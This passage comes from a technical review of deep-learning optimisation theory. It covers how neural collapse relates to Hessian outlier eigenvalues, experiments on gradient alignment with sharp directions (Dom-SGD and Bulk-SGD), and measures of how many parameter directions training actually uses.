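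The summary statistics are linked to the curvature of the loss. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) finds that the low-dimensional subspace underlying these statistics also contains the Hessian's outlier directions. SGD aligns with the outlier directions even when it ends at a poor classifier, though there are fewer of them in that case. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) shows that the outliers depend on the current values of the statistics. For some signal strengths, the Hessian has no outliers at the start, and one emerges shortly after training begins.

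## Deriving curvature and gradient structure from collapse

If neural collapse produces the few sharply curved directions of the loss, we should be able to calculate the Hessian from collapsed features. Papyan and colleagues sketched such an argument in 2020. Earlier studies had traced the Hessian's outliers to class means and its bulk to variation within classes. The outliers separate from the bulk only if the class means are larger than the within-class standard deviation. As variation within classes shrinks (NC1), the means must eventually dominate and the outliers must appear.

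The sketch has a gap because NC1 concerns last-layer features, so it determines how the scores respond to the last layer's weights but not to the weights of earlier layers. The sketch also needs a much weaker condition than collapse, since the scatter only has to be smaller than the means. Even with the gap filled, it would show that collapse is enough to produce outliers, not that outliers require collapse.

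### One layer of a deep linear network

Garrod and Keating filled the gap for a deep version of the unconstrained features model in their paper on low-dimensional spectra, released in 2024 and revised in May 2026. The free features pass through m weight matrices, W₁ to W_m, with no activation functions in between. Training minimises the squared loss, with weight decay on the features and every matrix. If the weight decay is weak enough, every global minimum has deep neural collapse, with perpendicular class means of equal length in every layer.

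Let h be the features that enter one weight matrix W_l. The product of all the later matrices, A = W_m⋯W_{l+1}, has C rows and turns a change in this layer's output into a change in the scores. If W_l changes by a small matrix Δ, an example's scores change by AΔh, and the curvature of the loss along Δ is the average of ‖AΔh‖² over the examples.

The simplest changes have the form Δ = uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Such a change adds output along u in response to features along v. Its curvature is

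‖Au‖² × average of ⟨v, h⟩²

The first factor measures how strongly the later layers pass u on to the scores, and the second measures how far the features extend along v. In matrix form, the layer's Hessian is

AᵀA ⊗ (average of hhᵀ)

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. Its eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. This leaves out the weight-decay term, which adds the same amount to every eigenvalue.

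Deep collapse determines both factors. The average of hhᵀ has C equal nonzero eigenvalues, with the incoming class means as eigenvectors. The rows of A are proportional to the class means in the next layer, so AᵀA also has C equal nonzero eigenvalues. The layer's Hessian therefore has C² equal nonzero eigenvalues, one for each ordered pair of classes. Moving the weights along the eigenvector for the pair (c, c′) adds some of class c's outgoing mean to the layer's output for images of class c′. The later layers then process those images more like images of class c.

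### Ten classes and 512 units

A layer that maps 512 units to 512 units has 262,144 weights. With ten collapsed classes, the loss is curved in 100 directions of weight space and flat in the other 262,044.

Collapse accounts for only part of this reduction. A has ten rows, so AᵀA has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues whatever the features are. If the features filled all 512 dimensions, the layer's Hessian would have 5,120 nonzero eigenvalues. The small number of outputs reduces the count from 262,144 to 5,120, and collapse reduces it further to 100.

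The theorem also gives the size of the eigenvalues. With three weight matrices, 100 examples per class and a weight decay λ of 0.001, the correct class gets a score of 0.968 instead of 1, and all 100 eigenvalues equal 0.030. These eigenvalues are the same in every layer because the class means grow from one layer to the next, while A has a correspondingly smaller effect as fewer matrices remain.

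The gradient for the layer has two parts. Weight decay contributes λW_l, and the data contribute the average of (Aᵀe)hᵀ, where e is the error, the scores minus their targets. At the minimum, the data part is a multiple of

Σ_c (outgoing mean of class c)(incoming mean of class c)ᵀ

It has ten equal components, one for each class paired with itself, and none for the 90 pairs of different classes. In the example, each component is −0.0018 when the means have unit length.

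The weight matrix is a multiple of the same sum. It maps each incoming class mean to the outgoing mean of the same class, and maps everything perpendicular to the incoming means to zero. W_l therefore has ten equal nonzero singular values, 1.76 in the example, and the other 502 are zero. Zangrando and colleagues had shown that collapse limits the rank of the weights, and this model also gives the singular vectors.

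Garrod and Keating also recover the counts in Papyan's decomposition, using a version of it for the squared loss. The part from class means has rank 10, the part from cross-class means has rank 90, and the part from individual examples is zero. Their prediction for the error signals that pass backwards through a layer fits less well: the model gives at most C nonzero eigenvalues, whereas Papyan measured C² outliers. Garrod and Keating suggest that the different loss function may be responsible.

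### From one layer to the whole network

The joint Hessian of all m matrices also has only C² large eigenvalues in total. A weight change that makes class 3 look more like class 7 has the same effect on the scores in any layer. The effects add up if the change occurs in every layer, but can cancel if it occurs in some layers and is reversed in others. The main part of the joint Hessian therefore has 100 nonzero eigenvalues, each m times as large as for a single layer, or 0.09 in the example. The remaining part vanishes as weight decay goes to zero.

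A real network also has layers that compute the features. To include them, the proof keeps their number fixed and lets the number of collapsed layers after them grow. It assumes that every pair of layers contributes a block of similar size to the Hessian, so the collapsed layers' blocks eventually dominate and the full Hessian has the same C² outliers.

This limit is far from ordinary networks. If ten layers compute the features and ten collapsed layers follow, the neglected part of the Hessian is, by the proof's estimate, 1.7 times as large as the part with the known structure. With a hundred collapsed layers, it is still 0.46 times as large. Each of the 100 outliers is only a tenth the size of the known part, so the estimate doesn't guarantee that they stand out until there are about 2,000 collapsed layers.

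The proof also makes the early layers a negligible share of the network, rather than showing that they have the predicted curvature. The theorem does not apply to a network like the MNIST one of Gur-Ari and colleagues, which had two hidden layers and where much of the leading eigenvector could lie in the first layer's weights.

### Cross-entropy separates the eigenvalues

Under the squared loss, all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the model has no mini-bulk. Garrod and Keating repeated the calculation for cross-entropy, at a collapsed solution that is stationary but not always the global minimum. When weight decay is weak and the scores are large, the leading part of a layer's Hessian has the following eigenvalues for ten classes:

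| Group | General number | Number for C = 10 | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading outlier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other outliers | C − 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Mini-bulk | C² − 3C + 1 | 71 | 0.1 |

This reproduces the three groups in Papyan's general scheme, including the single eigenvalue above the other outliers. The total is (C − 1)² = 81, whereas Papyan's scheme has C² = 100. Garrod and Keating attribute the shortfall to the missing ReLU. With ReLU, the class means tend to be perpendicular and span ten dimensions instead of nine. The scores still contribute only nine dimensions, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the cross-entropy. The change in the class means alone would therefore raise the total only to 90, which is also the most directions that Papyan's cross-class means can span.

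The gap between the outliers and the mini-bulk comes from the loss function, not from collapse, since softmax regression on ten fixed, perpendicular points has the same tenfold gap.

Garrod and Keating's cross-entropy formulas also imply a prediction about the gradient, which they leave for future work. At a stationary point, the data part of the gradient must equal −λW_l, and W_l is again a multiple of the sum over classes given above, which is exactly the leading eigenvector. The data part should therefore lie entirely along one direction in the top subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues did find most of the gradient in the top subspace, but it was spread over several eigenvectors.

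### ReLU layers

When the layers have ReLU activations, collapse is not the global minimum, so the theorems describe the best of the collapsed solutions. In these solutions, no feature is negative before the ReLU, so the ReLU changes nothing and the formulas for linear layers still hold.

However, the result depends on a convention for the ReLU's derivative at zero, where the derivative is undefined. Two class means without negative entries can be perpendicular only if no unit is active for both, so each unit outputs exactly zero for at least nine of the ten classes. Garrod and Keating set the derivative at zero to one, which lets changes pass through inactive units.

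Common software instead sets the derivative at the kink to zero. A change that makes class 3 look more like class 7 then has no effect on the scores, because the units for class 7 are inactive for class 3 and inactive units block every change. Only the pairs of a class with itself remain, so the same formula gives ten nonzero eigenvalues instead of 100. The ten corresponding directions contain the whole data part of the gradient. The number of outliers at the exact solution therefore depends on how one treats the kink, although Garrod and Keating regard it as merely obscuring the underlying structure.

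### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In simulations of the linear model with four classes, gradient descent reached the predicted eigenvectors to eight significant figures. This confirms the algebra and shows that training can find the collapsed solution, but it doesn't test the model's assumptions.

To do that, Garrod and Keating trained a ResNet-20 followed by four linear layers, each 64 units wide, using the squared loss and 5,000 images per class. They applied weight decay to the linear layers and to the features entering them, as in the model. They examined the Hessian of the third linear layer, which has 4,096 weights. Because the network has only ten outputs, this Hessian can have at most 640 nonzero eigenvalues, and complete collapse would reduce the number to 100.

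On MNIST, 100 outlier eigenvalues emerged early in training and gradually became more equal in size. Subtracting the class part of Papyan's decomposition removed ten of them, and subtracting the cross-class part removed 90. The predicted eigenvectors quickly aligned with the true ones. About a tenth of the gradient's squared length lay along each of the ten directions that pair a class with itself, and almost none lay along the other 90. A random direction in the space of 4,096 weights would hold a share of only about 0.0002, so this is a close match to the prediction. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern with more noise.

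A second MNIST experiment used ReLU in the added layers and ordinary weight decay on the parameters. The results were similar but noisier. This test is more important because it drops two of the model's main simplifications. All the published plots come from individual runs.

The tests are less independent than they look. The eigenvector test multiplies a predicted vector by the Hessian and checks whether its direction changes. When all 100 eigenvalues are equal, every linear combination of the 100 vectors passes, so the test confirms the 100-dimensional space they span but not the particular vectors. The gradient and weight tests also overlap, because the data part of the gradient must equal −λW_l once training has converged.

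All these measurements concern one layer placed after a ResNet, where collapse should be strongest. They do not test the theorem about the full Hessian or show that earlier layers have the same structure.

### A gradient that only balances weight decay

The gradient theorem holds at a minimum, where the total gradient is zero. In the numerical example, the data term pushes each of the ten components of W_l up by 0.0018, and weight decay pushes it down by the same amount. The weights therefore do not move, even though the data gradient has a definite direction. The theorem describes how the two terms cancel at the minimum and does not give the direction in which the weights move during training.

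This affects the comparison with Gur-Ari and colleagues, who by default trained without regularisation. In the linear model, as weight decay goes to zero, the correct score approaches one and the data part of the gradient vanishes. The gradients they measured had no weight decay to balance, and came instead from continued reduction of the loss or from noise.

We would also expect the data part of the gradient to lie in the space of nonzero eigenvalues even without collapse. Under the squared loss, both the gradient and the main part of the Hessian depend on the parameters only through the derivatives of the scores. If a weight change leaves every training score unchanged, the data loss has no slope along it and the main part of the Hessian has no curvature, so the data gradient is perpendicular to it. The informative result is that the data gradient lies in the span of only ten of the 100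 curved directions.

Even this result does not reproduce the observation that the gradient lies in the top subspace. Under the squared loss, the 100 eigenvalues are equal, so there is no distinct top ten-dimensional subspace. Ten directions drawn at random from the 100-dimensional space would contain, on average, a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

The class part of the decomposition also has rank C = 10, but it does not solve this problem because its directions differ from the gradient's. Its eigenvectors pair each incoming class mean with the *global* outgoing mean, whereas the gradient pairs each class with itself. By the theorem's formulas, the span of the class part contains only a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

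### The timing objection

Collapse develops in the terminal phase of training, but the gradient in the MNIST network became concentrated within the first 50 steps, too early for collapse to have caused the concentration.

Garrod and Keating say they use the model only for networks at convergence, not for how they train. Yet in their experiments, the right number of outliers and the predicted eigenvectors appear early in training. Garrod and Keating still conclude that deep neural collapse is the source of the low-dimensional spectra. Their theorems support the narrower conclusion that, at the minimum, the labels and weight decay jointly determine the features, weights and curvature, so that one can be calculated from another. The theorems don't establish which came first in training.

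Partial collapse may be enough to explain curvature and gradient structure in deep networks. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper features fell to about the number of classes within 75 steps, so some of the relevant structure does form early. But partial collapse cannot explain the high overlap between the gradient and its product with the Hessian in softmax regression, where the features are fixed.

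Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the overlap was also large when they computed the gradient and the Hessian on the test set, where features collapse much less than on training images. The exception was networks trained on random labels. In those networks, the labels of test images have no relation to their features, so the test classes cannot have distinct means.

### Outliers from clustered data

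Another line of theory assumes clustered data but does not assume collapse. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, by Ben Arous, Gheissari, Huang and Jagannath, is the longer version of their 2024 conference paper *High-dimensional SGD aligns with emerging outlier eigenspaces*. Its first model is softmax regression on C Gaussian clusters, trained with online SGD and weight decay.

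The curvature for one class's weight vector is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the input and p is the probability the model gives to that class. One of the paper's simulations has ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with means of length one and noise of variance 0.1 in every direction. Suppose the means are perpendicular and the model initially gives every class a probability of one tenth. The means then add 0.1 to the average of xxᵀ in ten directions, and the noise adds 0.1 in all 1,000. After multiplication by p(1 − p) = 0.09, the curvature matrix has ten eigenvalues of 0.018 and 990 of 0.009.

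The ten outliers exist before training starts, although the data are far from collapsed. A typical example is ten times as far from its class mean as that mean is from the origin. The NC1 ratio remains at 0.9 because the inputs are fixed. The class means still stand out because the noise is spread over 1,000 directions, while the means are concentrated in ten.

If the noise is small enough and the test set large enough, the outlier directions of the test Hessian lie close to the span of the class means throughout training. Each class's weight vector starts in a random direction and moves close to the same span after a number of steps proportional to the dimension. The remaining error is of the same order as the noise variance. Because this result describes the parameters themselves, it is more informative about where training moves them than a measurement of the gradient's direction.

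When the means are perpendicular and the classes equally common, training also separates the outliers from one another. In each class's block of the Hessian, the eigenvector for that class's mean becomes the leading one. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* calculates how this separation begins. The C equal outliers split immediately, with one rising and the other C − 1 falling, while the bulk stays the same to a first approximation.

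The data in the second model of *Spectral alignment* have four clusters and two labels, with means μ and −μ for one label and ν and −ν for the other. No linear classifier can separate these labels, so the network must learn features in a hidden layer of ReLU units. At the start of training, the Hessian block for the output weights has a single outlier eigenvalue because ReLU outputs are never negative. As the first layer learns the cluster means, the hidden features of the four clusters grow until four outliers separate from the bulk of the spectrum.

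The paper compares this process to neural collapse, but the hidden features do not collapse to one point per label. A ReLU unit that responds to μ outputs zero for −μ, so the mean features of these two clusters have no active unit in common and can coincide only if both are zero. The model therefore has outliers and alignment with two clusters per label, and the number of outliers depends on the number of clusters. In the MNIST experiment with odd and even labels, however, ten digits gave only two large eigenvalues. The two results do not directly conflict, because the model's outliers come from one layer's block, while the experiment's eigenvalues come from the whole Hessian.

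These theorems apply only to networks with one or two layers trained with online SGD, and they assume Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. They show that outliers and alignment can occur without collapse, but they don't show that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet.

### Dominant class means as a common cause

Both lines of theory rely on class means that are large relative to the competing scatter. The inputs already meet this condition in softmax regression on clustered data, but in the four-cluster network the first layer has to create it. Complete collapse is the extreme case where the scatter is zero.

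The gradient can follow the class means even when the scatter is large. Suppose that softmax regression starts with all weights at zero and has equally many examples in every class. Each class then has a probability of 1/C for every input, and the gradient for class c's weights is exactly

−(μ_c − μ_G)/C

where the means are now those of the inputs. The scatter cancels completely, because all examples of a class have the same error. The first training step therefore lies entirely in the span of the centred class means. If those means also dominate the average of xxᵀ, this span is sharply curved as well, and the gradient lies in the top subspace from the start.

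The same cancellation can occur in any layer of a deep linear network. The data part of the gradient is the average of (Aᵀe)hᵀ, so if all examples of a class have the same error e, only the class mean of h matters. Early in training, errors within a class may be similar because the network has not yet learned to tell easy images from hard ones. Later, most of the error comes from a few hard images, and their deviations from the class mean no longer cancel. Collapse could then keep the gradient near the class means, because examples with identical features also have identical errors. Collapse could therefore help sustain the alignment late in training even if it did not start it.

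Shuffled labels are the hardest case for an explanation based on clusters in the data, because the ten label groups have almost the same average image. Gur-Ari and colleagues still found ten large eigenvalues after training on MNIST with shuffled labels. The network may have created distinct class means in its hidden layers, which would support a role for learned features and perhaps for partial collapse.

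The Hessian can also have about C large eigenvalues without any class structure in the features. Features that are never negative usually have a large global mean, which gives the average of hhᵀ one dominant eigenvalue. Multiplying it by the C eigenvalues of AᵀA gives about C large Hessian eigenvalues. Garrod and Keating observed such a dominant eigenvalue in the features of their ReLU model partway through training, before it shrank to the size of the others. A count close to C is therefore weak evidence for collapse, because the number of outputs can also produce it.

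A large global mean explains the number of outliers better than it explains the direction of the gradient. When the output biases are optimal, the errors average to zero over the training set. In a linear network, the global mean then cancels out of the gradient, which depends only on the covariance between errors and features. The gradient can lie in sharply curved directions only if the features have large variation that is related to the labels. Distinct class means provide this variation, and can do so long before the features collapse.

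## Experiments that confine training to a few directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient points mostly along sharply curved directions, but this does not show that the network learns by moving along them. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by updating the parameters with only one part of the gradient. They found that the larger part, which lies along the sharply curved directions, contributed almost nothing to lowering the loss.

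### Removing one part of every update

Song and colleagues trained three small networks: a fully connected one on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used the squared loss, batches of 50 examples, and learning rates small enough for the loss to fall almost steadily. The top subspace had one dimension per class, which meant ten for each image dataset and two for the sentences.

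During training they tracked the ratio ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, which is the square root of f_top. Once its running average passed 0.95 (about 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length), they switched to one of two modified updates:

θ ← θ − ηPg (Dom-SGD)

θ ← θ − η(I − P)g (Bulk-SGD)

Here g is the gradient on the current batch and P is the projection onto the top subspace. Dom-SGD recomputes P at every step, so it can follow the top subspace as that subspace rotates.

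Dom-SGD stopped making progress, and its loss slowly rose over long runs. Bulk-SGD lowered the training loss about as well as ordinary SGD, despite discarding most of each update. Under Dom-SGD the weights stayed near the switching point, while the other two methods moved them away from it at similar rates. In a preliminary experiment on the full MNIST dataset, test accuracy followed the same pattern.

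The switch came when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network and 69 per cent for the transformer, which would score about 50 per cent by guessing. Training accuracy could still rise a lot in both networks, so Dom-SGD did not fail because training was nearly complete. Both networks were also far from the terminal phase, in which neural collapse develops.

Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss and in VGG11 and ResNet-8 networks on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues compared it only with ordinary SGD in these runs, so their evidence that the bulk component is sufficient comes from the smaller networks.

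The top subspace does seem to matter in the first few dozen steps. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the experiment on MNIST, switching to Dom-SGD at different steps. When they switched at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50. This fits the calculation for softmax regression, where the first step from zero weights lies entirely in the span of the class means.

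### Noise as the source of the alignment

Song and colleagues next replaced SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. With the same learning rates and starting weights, the gradient moved almost entirely out of the top subspace. When they switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch descent at step 20,000, the alignment disappeared almost immediately. Switching from full-batch descent to SGD restored it just as quickly.

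The loss and the leading eigenvalues changed smoothly across these switches. The two methods also followed nearly the same path, since the distance between their weights stayed small compared with the distance each had travelled. Adding noise increased the alignment, whether the noise came from smaller batches or from random numbers added to full-batch updates.

This is strong evidence that neither collapsed features nor the curvature they produce are enough to explain the gradient's direction. At nearby points with similar curvature, the gradient can lie almost entirely inside the top subspace or almost entirely outside it, depending on the noise. The theorems on gradient structure apply to other situations, such as a minimum where the gradient balances weight decay.

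### A valley with two parameters

Song and colleagues reproduce the alignment and its disappearance in a model with two parameters and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The model has two training examples, with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L. Training starts at x = y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.0001. Full-batch descent then gives

x ← 0.9x and y ← 0.9999y

The gradient along x is 1000x and the gradient along y is y, so the gradient along x starts out a thousand times as large. But x shrinks so quickly that the gradient along x is the smaller one after 66 steps. From then on the gradient points mostly along y, which takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

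SGD picks one of the two examples at random for each step, which adds a term with a random sign:

x ← 0.9x ∓ 0.01y and y ← 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

Now x cannot settle at zero, because every step moves it by 0.01y in one direction or the other. Over a few dozen steps y barely changes, so the mean square v of x settles where

v = 0.81v + 0.0001y²

This gives v ≈ 0.00053y², so x has a typical size of 0.023y. The gradient along x is then about 23y, or 23 times the gradient along y, and accounts for 99.8 per cent of the gradient's squared length. But the lasting progress is along y, which shrinks on average at the same rate as without noise. The random steps in x shrink along with y, so the gradient stays mostly along x all the way to the minimum.

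The loss is shaped like a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor. Noise keeps pushing the parameters up the steep sides, and most of the gradient points back towards the floor. Dom-SGD can only move across the valley, while Bulk-SGD moves along it. Song and colleagues suggest that the loss of a real network has a similar shape. They found that projecting full-batch updates onto the top subspace left the weights almost motionless, as expected if the weights already lay on the valley floor.

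The model matches Bulk-SGD less well, because Bulk-SGD freezes x at the switch. If y is y₀ at that moment and x is 0.023y₀, the frozen x permanently adds about 0.26y₀² to the loss. Ordinary SGD's loss falls below this level after about 5,300 steps. Bulk-SGD kept pace with SGD in the real networks, perhaps because the networks' top subspace rotates, which lets later updates remove old displacements.

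### When a step in the top subspace raises the loss

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse how the learning rate produces these effects when the loss is quadratic. Consider one eigenvector with curvature λ, gradient component a and noise variance κ². The expected change in the loss from a step along it is

−ηa² + ½ηλ·η(a² + κ²)

so the step lowers the loss on average only if

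η < 2a²/(λ(a² + κ²))

In the two-parameter model, a² along x settles at about 526y², and the noise variance is (100y)² = 10,000y². The limit along x is therefore 0.0001, which equals the learning rate in use, so each step on average removes as much displacement as its noise adds. The limit along y is about 0.32. From this state, any learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.32 would raise the expected loss for a step along x alone and lower it for a step along y alone.

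Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the gap in curvature is large enough, unless the gradient is almost perfectly aligned with the sharp directions. They also prove that, with a constant learning rate and a distant starting point, the alignment falls and then stabilises at a high level. Their theory assumes that curvature is fixed and that the number of sharp directions grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But a classifier's curvature changes during training, and only ten of its millions of directions may be sharp.

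### Large learning rates

Alignment can also arise without noise. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.1, its largest Hessian eigenvalue rose to about 2/η = 20 and stayed there, a regime called the edge of stability. At that curvature the parameters oscillate across the valley, so the gradient points mostly in that direction. Projecting the updates onto the top subspace again stopped progress, but projecting them onto the bulk subspace did not.

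Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update, reduces the updates' alignment with the top subspace. It cancels gradients that keep changing sign and accumulates those that persist. With a momentum of 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its single-step effect. In the MNIST network, momentum raised the effective learning rate in the bulk subspace from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowered it in the top subspace to about 0.001. The Adam optimiser's updates were even less aligned. Restricting either method to the top subspace still halted progress.

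### What the sharp directions contribute

Movement in the top subspace helps limit curvature, though it does little to lower the loss. Song and colleagues found that Dom-SGD reduced the largest eigenvalue, while Bulk-SGD raised it faster than ordinary SGD. They suspect that noise in the sharp directions pushes training towards flatter regions.

To test training without this effect, Zakarin and Singh used Bulk-SGD from the first step. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.001, a convolutional network reached about 42 per cent test accuracy whether or not they removed the ten leading directions. Larger learning rates often made training diverge. For a fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.1, removing 20 directions cut test accuracy from 41 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent.

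In the unstable runs, the gradients grew during training and the eigenvalues kept rising, including those outside the removed subspace. Once one of those exceeds 2/η, the remaining updates become unstable too, so removing a fixed number of sharp directions prevents instability only temporarily.

Zakarin and Singh also switched to Bulk-SGD after 6,000 ordinary steps on MNIST and raised the learning rate. At first the loss fell faster than under SGD at the same learning rate, but training later became unstable. In another experiment they kept both components and varied their sizes. A larger bulk component gave a lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from giving relatively more weight to the top component. It is unclear whether this would hold with more than 5,000 training images.

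### Scaling the two parts separately

Removing a component completely makes its effects on speed and stability hard to separate. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the top component of each update by α and the bulk component by γ. In a small transformer trained on film-review sentences, varying α from 0.1 to 3 barely changed training speed, but larger α caused more spikes in the loss. Raising γ to 3 made training much faster. Raising both to 3, which triples the learning rate, made training diverge.

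With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 took 50 epochs to match the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. These runs used accurate estimates of the leading Hessian eigenvectors, so they extend the results of Song and colleagues to standard architectures.

Computing those eigenvectors is too slow for larger models. Updates vary most along the sharp directions, so Zhou and colleagues instead estimated these directions by applying principal component analysis to recent updates, separately for each block of parameters. Two language models of 72 million and 134 million parameters and an image transformer trained on ImageNet needed about half as many steps with this method as with the standard AdamW optimiser. For the smaller language model, training time fell from 10.7 to 5.9 hours, but peak memory per processor rose from 10.2 to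 18.2 gigabytes. A compressed version used 11.5 gigabytes and kept most of the improvement in loss.

The large-model runs are good evidence that the method works. They are weaker evidence about curvature because the estimated directions may not match the top subspace of the full Hessian.

Local SGD gives a further check on the role of noise. In this method, copies of a network train separately on several machines for a few steps and then average their weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four copies that took five steps between averages. Training stalled when they projected the averaged update onto the top subspace, but not when they projected it onto the bulk subspace.

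The copies differed from one another mostly along the sharp directions. Gradient noise tends to be larger along these directions, which can outweigh the stronger pull of the steep sides back towards the valley floor. Suppose that the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. By the formula of Dimlioglu and colleagues, the variance of the disagreement after five steps is then about 27 times as large along a direction where ηλ is 0.5 as along one where it is 0.005. The copies therefore tend to differ more in their position across the valley than in their progress along it.

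### Random subspaces

Dom-SGD fails in one particular small subspace, but training can succeed in others. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricts training to a random subspace chosen in advance. It defines a task's "intrinsic dimension" as the smallest number of dimensions at which such training starts to find solutions.

The parameters are θ = θ₀ + Qz, where θ₀ is the starting point, Q is a fixed random matrix and z contains the d numbers that training can change. A summary on Uber's engineering site gives an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a fully connected MNIST network with about 200,000 parameters.

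A simplified example shows why training can succeed in 750 random directions but fail in the ten sharpest. Suppose that fitting the training data imposes 750 independent linear conditions on the parameters. A random 750-dimensional subspace provides 750 adjustable numbers, which is almost always enough to satisfy all the conditions exactly. The ten sharpest directions provide only ten, so training in them can remove the steepest errors but leaves most of the conditions unmet.

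Training can succeed in the random subspace without the subspace containing any special direction. On average, the subspace holds only 0.4 per cent of the squared length of any direction chosen beforehand. This success shows that solutions are plentiful, but it does not imply that ordinary training would have stayed in a 750-dimensional subspace. The subspace also has 75 times as many dimensions as there are classes, so the result does not support the idea that learning takes place in about C directions.

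A network's intrinsic dimension varies with the training setup. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* reports that the chance of reaching a target loss jumps from zero to one at a threshold dimension. A lower target loss raises this threshold, while a better starting point reduces it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured value also depends on the optimiser. In its experiments, networks retrained after most of their weights were removed often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable parameters than random subspaces needed.

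### Subspaces taken from past training

A subspace chosen with knowledge of the training path can be much smaller. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) records a network's parameters at several points during training and uses principal component analysis to find a subspace that approximately contains them. According to Song and colleagues, the group that developed this method trained a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 in a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. *Trainable Weight Averaging* (2022), a later paper on the same approach, describes the earlier performance of random subspaces as unsatisfactory.

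This does not conflict with the failure of Dom-SGD, because the two subspaces contain different directions. Over 20,000 steps of the two-parameter model, y falls from 1 to about 0.14, while x soon fluctuates by at most a few hundredths. Principal component analysis of the recorded positions would therefore pick out y, the direction of progress. The same analysis of individual updates, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues, would pick out x, because a typical step changes x by about 0.01y and y by only about 0.0002y.

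The small size of a subspace built from past training is less impressive if the recorded points include the end of a successful run. The straight line from the start to the end already contains a good solution, so a single direction is enough, even if the original path curved through thousands of dimensions. Retraining in the subspace is more informative if all the recorded points come from early in the run, because it then has to find a solution that the original run had not reached by that point.

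A few large principal components are poor evidence that training uses only a few directions, because a random walk can produce them too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that in a long random walk in many dimensions, the k-th component's share of the variance falls as 1/k². The first component accounts for about 61 per cent and the first five for 89 per cent, although every step goes in a new random direction. They also found that the component variances for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet resembled those of a random walk with drift.

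### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Another way to count directions is to measure how the trained parameters change when the starting point changes slightly. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Each singular value of this matrix is the factor by which training magnifies or shrinks a small change to the starting point in the corresponding direction.

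Belrose and Scherlis's main network had one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters, and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits. Training magnified changes to the initial parameters along about 500 directions and shrank them along about 750. Along about 3,000 others, which they call the "bulk", the singular values were extremely close to one, and a change kept both its size and its direction. A larger network with 61,706 parameters, trained on MNIST, also had most of its singular values very close to one.

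This bulk differs from the bulk subspace of the Hessian, which contains everything outside the C sharpest directions. The difference is visible when the two-parameter model is given a third parameter, z, that does not affect the loss. The table shows what 20,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent do to a small change in each starting value.

| Parameter | Curvature | Subspace of the Hessian | Factor after training | In the Jacobian's bulk? |
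|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1000 | Top | 0 (to many decimal places) | No |
| y | 1 | Bulk | 0.14 | No |
| z | 0 | Bulk | 1 | Yes |

The useful direction, y, lies in the Hessian's bulk but not in the Jacobian's, so training can succeed when confined to the Hessian's bulk and fail when confined to the Jacobian's.

Belrose and Scherlis confirmed the second half of this by restricting training to directions from each region. When they used the directions with singular values closest to one, training failed until they included about 4,000 of the 4,810, many more than the bulk contains. Several hundred to a thousand directions from either of the other regions were enough. The paper's text and one of its captions give different figures for these two regions, so only the rough size is reliable.

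Moving the trained parameters along the Jacobian's bulk barely changed the network's predictions on test digits but affected its predictions on images of random noise. Such directions can arise when, for example, a pixel is blank in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel never receive a gradient from the data, whatever the labels are, and they affect predictions only on images where the pixel isn't blank.

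The bulk stayed similar when the researchers changed the random starting point or shuffled the labels, but it almost disappeared when they trained on random noise. The input images therefore largely determine which directions stay unused, whereas the number of large Hessian eigenvalues depends on the labels. The roughly 1,800 directions outside the bulk are far fewer than the network's parameters but far more than its ten classes.

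## Experiments that strengthen, weaken or prevent collapse

If collapse produces the few sharply curved directions of the loss, a network prevented from collapsing should have a different Hessian. Researchers can alter collapse without changing the task, for example by switching the optimiser, adjusting weight decay or adding a penalty to the loss. When they have done so, they have mostly measured accuracy, transfer to new tasks and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Those measurements show whether collapse is useful, but not whether it causes the other low-dimensional structure.

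### Optimisers and the form of weight decay

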